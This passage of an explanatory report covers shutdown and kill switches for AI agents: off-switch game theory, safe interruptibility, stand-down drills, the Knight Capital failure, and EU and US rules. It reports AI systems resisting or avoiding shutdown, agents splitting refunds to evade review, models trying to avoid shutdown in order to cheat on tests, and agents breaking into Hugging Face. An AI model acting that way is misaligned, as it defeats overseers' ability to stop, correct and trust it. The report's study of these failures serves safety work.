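$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-q) + 0.4 \times (-10) \times q = 6 - 10q.$$

This is more than 2 only while *q* is below 0.4. With equal gains and losses, the same calculation gives a general threshold. If the robot believes that an action is good with probability *p*, which is at least one half, waiting is better only when

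$$q < 1 - p.$$

The robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If it is completely certain, any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

A robot that is confident in its judgement can be right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But resisting is dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced. For example, a refund agent with reversed instructions could be certain that its wrong refunds are right.

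A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here *π*′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of informed advice, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

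If a designer made the robot as uncertain as possible, it would be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that their game covers a single decision and that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

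### Later work on corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Later papers disagree about whether corrigibility requires the agent to be uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that in its model, when the human makes mistakes, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has this uncertainty, though the uncertainty may not be enough.

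*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. In the refund fleet, for example, an agent may have read a courier's report that the reviewer hasn't seen. It could then expect the reviewer to refuse a refund the customer is owed, which has the same effect as a higher *q*.

The same paper cites a different approach by Nayebi, which doesn't need uncertainty. It ranks the agent's goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If obeying a shutdown order ranks above the task, the agent has no reason to disobey for the sake of the task. Shavit and colleagues likewise suggest making graceful shutdown an agent's primary goal, but they warn that this may not be feasible when the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

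In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button, while one that prefers what happens after shutdown will try to press it itself.

Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He argues that the theorem and similar results need many more assumptions to show that shutting down a catastrophic system would be difficult. He also warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make agents perform much worse, which he calls a "safety tax".

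### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent trained by reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and learns from the rewards, could also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims to ensure that such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, so it should learn to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and a person then switches the robot off and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes now earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended this, because the interruptions were not part of the task.

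Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it still learns the behaviour that would be right if it were never interrupted again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings, though whether this works depends on how the agent learns.

Two standard methods keep an estimate, *Q*, of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After an action that earns reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the methods move the estimate towards different targets:

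$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{taken}}).$$

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, so forced actions lower its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action the robot would have chosen itself.

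The proof requires the robot to sometimes ignore the button early in its training, because constant interruptions could keep it from trying everything it needs to try. The probability that it obeys then rises towards 1. Ignoring the button may be acceptable in a simulation but not for agents that move real money.

Fleets add another difficulty because agents can learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

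El Mhamdi and colleagues require that what an agent learns from an experience doesn't depend on whether interruptions are possible. Agents that can see one another's actions meet this requirement under realistic conditions, but agents that see only their own actions may not. The remedy for the second group is to signal each interruption and remove the affected observations from their training data. This requires care because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, simply deleting interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias.

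Something similar could happen at the refund shop if it trains new agents on completed claims and rewards speed, while refunds above 50 dollars wait for approval. The agents might learn to split an 80-dollar refund into two of 40 dollars, which would satisfy the rule but avoid review.

### What carries over to language-model agents

An operator can't tell from these results whether a current agent will accept a stop. The off-switch game assumes a robot that calculates expected value from explicit beliefs about what a human wants, but a language model produces text, and nobody can read off a value of *p* to compare with the reviewer's *q*. The game is more useful as a warning to developers against training overconfident agents.

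The proofs about Q-learning cover agents that keep a table of values for a limited number of situations. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safe. A deployed model doesn't normally change its internal settings during a task, so being paused won't teach it to avoid later pauses. The risk returns if the developer trains the next version on records of those tasks.

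*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, and could try to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. They stopped trying to avoid shutdown when a prompt gave them a version of the goal designed to accept correction. This result is encouraging, but a prompt only influences a model and does not force it to comply.

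Some models have interfered with a shutdown in controlled tests, Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports. But *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to avoid shutdown doesn't prove that a model has a goal of self-preservation. An operator doesn't need to know whether an agent has such a goal if the kill switch works without the agent's cooperation and the agent can't reach it. El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge", and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. Installing one that works has also turned out to be hard for fleets that spread their work across queues, sub-agents and outside services.

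### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a stand-down drill to prove that agents can be stopped. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access its systems. The agents must be working as a team when the drill begins, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

Tsipursky suggests withdrawing permission halfway through a set of harmless simulated changes, some of them still waiting in a queue. Adapted to the refund fleet, the drill could work as follows:

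1. All 500 agents process made-up claims through a test payment service. Some have started sub-agents, some refunds are waiting in a queue, and one agent has scheduled an e-mail for later.
2. Halfway through, the employee on call receives an alarm without prior warning and stops the fleet by the usual route.
3. Someone outside the refund team reads the records of the test payment service and the mail server to find out when the last action took effect.
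4. The same person tries the revoked credentials, looks for sub-agents that are still running, and checks that the logs are complete.
5. Staff handle urgent claims by hand while the agents are stopped.
6. The shop restarts the agents and checks that no cancelled refund goes out.

The fifth step follows a recommendation in Eurasia Review that operators show they can continue essential work without the AI. The author also proposes judging a stop by whether it comes "within the time the mission requires". For the refund shop, that is the time its loss limit allows.

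If the fleet stops in time, the shop enters the measured result in each agent's declaration. If it doesn't, the shop repairs the fault or reduces the agents' authority until the exposure is below the limit. Tsipursky recommends expanding authority carefully after successful tests and, if a test fails, only after a repair. The shop could start with five agents that have passed a drill and repeat the drill before moving to 50.

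The drill should also come before a restart. In October 2026, three US agencies similarly advised organisations that train and test highly capable agents to confirm that shutdown mechanisms, monitors and logs work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A successful drill is limited evidence that the stop will work in an emergency. If the shop passes one drill every month for a year, it can be 95% confident only that the stop fails no more than about 22% of the time, assuming that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 showed that varying the drill teaches an operator more than repeating it.

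The drill also starts with an alarm that the shop arranged, so it measures how quickly staff respond but not whether anyone would notice a reversed eligibility test. The shop needs separate exercises to measure detection. For example, a colleague could secretly plant faulty instructions in the test fleet and time how long the refund team takes to find them.

The test environment may differ from the real one in ways that matter. An agent might have access to a real mail server that the engineers forgot to copy, or a bank might process payments faster than the test service does. Agents that can recognise a drill may also behave differently in one. The shop can reduce these doubts by occasionally stopping the live fleet. At 5 cents per delayed refund, a five-minute pause costs about $250, or $3,000 a year if the shop does it every month.

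The drill result also becomes outdated when the fleet changes. If an engineer gives the refund agents a new tool for issuing gift cards, the last drill tested a fleet without that tool. The launch gate should treat the measured time to stop as missing until the shop runs another drill.

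## Laws and official guidance that require a stop

As of early December 2026, most laws that would require a company to be able to stop its AI systems had either not passed or not yet taken effect. US stock-market rules have required brokers to put automatic limits on their trading since 2011, but a failure in 2012 showed that a firm can be subject to such a rule and still have no working way to stop trading.

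### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the firm, traces the failure to Power Peg, a SMARS feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the program. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

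In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to begin on 1 August. Engineers intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated it. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The staged release did not expose the mistake, presumably because orders with the flag only began to arrive on 1 August.

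| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's systems begin sending staff e-mails that name SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Staff have received 97 of these e-mails, and nobody has acted on them |
| After 9:30 | The eighth server sends millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders. Senior staff see large positions building up |
| During the incident | Technicians remove the new code from the seven servers where it works, and those servers start running Power Peg too |
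| About 45 minutes after the start | The orders stop |

By then Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

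Knight's technicians went back to the previous version, a standard response to a bad release. That version contained the fault, so the rollback spread it from one server to all eight. SMARS kept trading while the technicians tried to diagnose it. They could have disconnected it from the market without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for halting it. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

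Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, so an automatic block tied to that limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, faster than any technician could. Even a $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses also grew at their average rate. But Knight had not connected the account's limit to any system that could block orders. Staff watched the positions in a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another trading group at Knight had an automatic shutdown that halted some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit.

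### The Market Access Rule and its European counterpart

Knight was already breaking the law before it lost the money. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011, with extra time until November for some parts. A broker with direct access to an exchange must:

- block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a financial limit set in advance
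- block orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates
- keep a written description of these controls
- review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

The first duty resembles the exposure limit in the previous section, but software enforces it before every order. None of the four duties is called a kill switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes controls that halt a malfunctioning system among the lessons for other brokers.

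Knight's staff assessed its compliance by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They concluded that this satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The list was still incomplete a year later. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, which the SEC describes as an unintentional drafting error. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data at the market open and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

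Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it probably added little to the incentive to avoid such losses.

This case is poor evidence of how well the rule works, because Knight did not follow it. The SEC argues that a second technician checking the installation, or a system for acting on the 97 e-mails, could have prevented the loss, which is plausible but judged in hindsight. To know how much the rule has prevented, regulators would have to count the runaway orders that other brokers' limits have blocked, and these rarely make the news.

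Since January 2018, the European Union's technical standard for automated trading, RTS 6, has required investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order. Each year, as part of a self-assessment, they must test whether their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand unusually heavy trading.

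At Knight, cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the 4 million completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders unless someone also stopped the program. The duty to identify the source of each order might have helped more, because Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. A refund shop needs the same information to stop only the agents with faulty instructions.

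### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can borrow money. Providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that a person can oversee their operation. Where appropriate, that person must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

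Article 14 requires more than a power switch because the system must stop in a "safe state". If stopping an agent partway through its work could leave a customer database half converted, for example, the provider would have to design a checkpoint as well as a stop button. But Article 14 sets no maximum time to stop and does not specifically require anyone to rehearse a stop. It would probably not cover the refund fleet, since the Act does not list refunding lost parcels as a high-risk use.

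The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsor's copy, dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)).

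The bill covers any system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year and could change them.

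Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The same kind of incident would allow the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, to order a company to act. The bill lists four kinds:

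| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| The system does something unintended that kills people or causes economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

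The company would have to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. An outside check might have found a problem sooner in July 2026, when OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down a family of models but one version kept running for six more days.

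A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe that much in 25 days.

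The bill does not expressly require a company to test its shutdown before an emergency, and one exception could weaken the incentive to do so. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the violation doesn't count. A company that has never tested its switch could receive an order and only then find that the switch doesn't work. On a plain reading, it could escape a penalty by repairing the switch within 30 days, though a court might read the exception more narrowly. The Secretary could close this gap by requiring drills in the rules, or at least recommend them in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires the department to publish.

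A federal order would also come too late for many faults. Knight lost its money in 45 minutes, which leaves little time for one official to establish the facts and consult two others. Such an order suits an incident that lasts for days, such as a model that keeps attacking other companies' systems. In the first minutes, only the operator's own limits and staff can stop a fault.

### The incident that the bill might not cover

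The AI Kill Switch Act became public two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and news reports linked the two. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not yet released the model.

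The first point is open to argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. The second point is harder to dispute. The sponsor's copy of the text predates OpenAI's disclosure by more than a week, which may explain why the bill fits this case poorly. A company could lose control of its most capable model before release, when the model may have the fewest safeguards, and the department might have no power to intervene.

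The bill would also leave out most operators of agents. The refund shop runs 500 agents on someone else's model and earns far less than $500 million from it, so the bill would not require the shop to be able to stop them. The model's developer would have to be able to suspend the shop's account, which would stop the agents from producing new requests, but refunds already in the queue could still go out.

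### Two other bills and their prospects

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and let the developer decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked the Senate on 16 September 2026 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better first. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study it, but Kennedy rejected the idea because he thought another study would cause delay.

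The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to the problem of running a fleet. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. It would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that use agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists what the standards would cover:

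- a continuous inventory of every agent running on an organisation's systems
- proof of who built and operates each agent
- live monitoring for agents that exceed their limits
- the ability to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

These standards would be voluntary for most companies, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. A refund shop that sold nothing to the government could ignore the standards, but its agent software suppliers might still follow them, because many software suppliers want federal customers.

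None of the three bills had become law by early December. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills. In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse.

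His position will then be stronger. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. But the president, who has resisted limits on the industry, will still be in office. Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan laws but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, though the proposals include a kill switch for certain companies (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

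### Official advice without penalties

Until such laws take effect, operators have mostly voluntary guidance. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommended a registry and expiring credentials, which would make agents easier to find and cut off, but ignoring this guidance is not itself illegal.

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies advised confirming before a restart that shutdown mechanisms work, but this advice is voluntary too. The same test would be even more useful before the first launch, when a failure would only cause a delay. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, and AP describes its main measures as internal and external audits.

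### Existence, testing and authority

The table compares the rules on whether an operator must demonstrate a stop before it gives agents authority, as recommended in the previous section, and on who may order a stop.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must a stop exist? | Must the firm test it? | Who may order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule (US) | In force | Yes, as automatic blocks on orders | Yearly review, but no set drill | The broker |
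| RTS 6 (EU) | In force | Yes, for unexecuted orders | Yes, under heavy trading, every year | The investment firm |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No specific drill | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In committee | Yes, for the largest providers | No express duty | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
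| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Blocked in the Senate | Yes, for advanced models | Kennedy's public case mentions no test | The developer |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Introduced | Through NIST standards, which bind federal buyers and contractors | The sponsors' summary mentions no test | The organisation running the agents |

The trading rules require more proof than the AI proposals do. This may be partly because a broker's losses are easy to express as a number, so a regulator can require a limit and check whether it works. The operator of a fleet that issues refunds could meet the same kind of requirement. An AI model with millions of users in different industries has no single loss limit, which makes it harder to write a test into law. The law could still require a company to show how long it takes to shut the model down and what remains running afterwards.

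Only the AI Kill Switch Act would give a public official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the power to order a stop. California emergency officials already have a narrower power to order a fleet of driverless cars to leave an area. A fire officer can see that a road is blocked, but the Secretary would have to rely largely on information from the company.

### Copies and agents beyond the developer's reach

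A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not a copy on someone else's. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and run. A covered company that had published the weights of its hosted model could obey an order to shut down its service while thousands of copies continued to run. A developer that only publishes weights might not be covered, because the bill applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or a similar mechanism.

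The bill partly accounts for this by requiring the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights. That could bring more developers under the law, but it would not recall weights that people have already downloaded. A legal kill switch is therefore useful mainly for models whose weights remain private. This limited power can still be worth having, because someone can stop an incident that involves a hosted model.

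*ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the shutdown duty as covering AI agents too. Agents that run on customers' computers are less of a problem for a shutdown when they depend on a hosted model, because they can get no further output from the model once the developer stops it, wherever those computers are.

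The agent may be able to switch to another model, though, and businesses that fear losing their supplier have good reason to prepare this fallback. If the refund fleet's harness changed supplier automatically, the shop would keep serving customers when the first model went down. But if the shop's own instructions were at fault, the second model would follow them too, and the wrong refunds would continue. Only the shop could stop its fleet in that case, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not require it to have a way to do so.

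### Damage to services that depend on the model

Paul mainly objected that a broad mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related concern about businesses that would lose a model they rely on.

Supporters reply that a shutdown need not be the first step. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could begin by having a company limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability. It also says the bill could require developers to move dependent services to a backup. However, the bill's text only tells the Secretary to consider requiring these gradual measures, and to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, when writing the rules, and it does not guarantee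 that a backup will exist.

The bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident, but it does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the stop itself would cause. An order could therefore be proportionate to the incident and still cut off a hospital. Requiring the Secretary to consider that harm would answer much of the objection without weakening the power to act.

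Officials can order a narrower stop only if one already exists, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models from all its users in June 2026 showed. The duty to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use may therefore protect services that depend on a model better than any promise of restraint.

### Misuse by the government

A government that can order a model to stop could use that power against a company it dislikes. Two of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act are broad enough to make this a serious concern. The bill counts a system as having lost control if it pursues a goal its operator did not intend, even if nobody is harmed. AI models misunderstand their users every day, and a hostile official could describe many of those mistakes as unintended goals. The company would have to obey at once and might wait up to a week for the Secretary's answer, though it could go to court in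 the meantime.

Anadolu notes that the government would have no direct access to developers' servers, so an official could not secretly switch off a model. The Secretary would also have to consult two other officials, report every order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sued. These safeguards do more to reveal misuse than to prevent it, because all three officials serve the same president, and a week without its main product could do a company lasting damage.

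Kennedy avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the companies, but a company loses revenue whenever it stops its own model, while other people may bear most of the harm if it waits. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting a company stop its model at any time and limiting a government order to a few days unless a judge extends it. California's orders to driverless fleets already expire unless an official renews them. A model that is still dangerous when the order expires would need a quick hearing, but that burden is reasonable because it prevents one official from having sole control over a switch that can affect millions of people.
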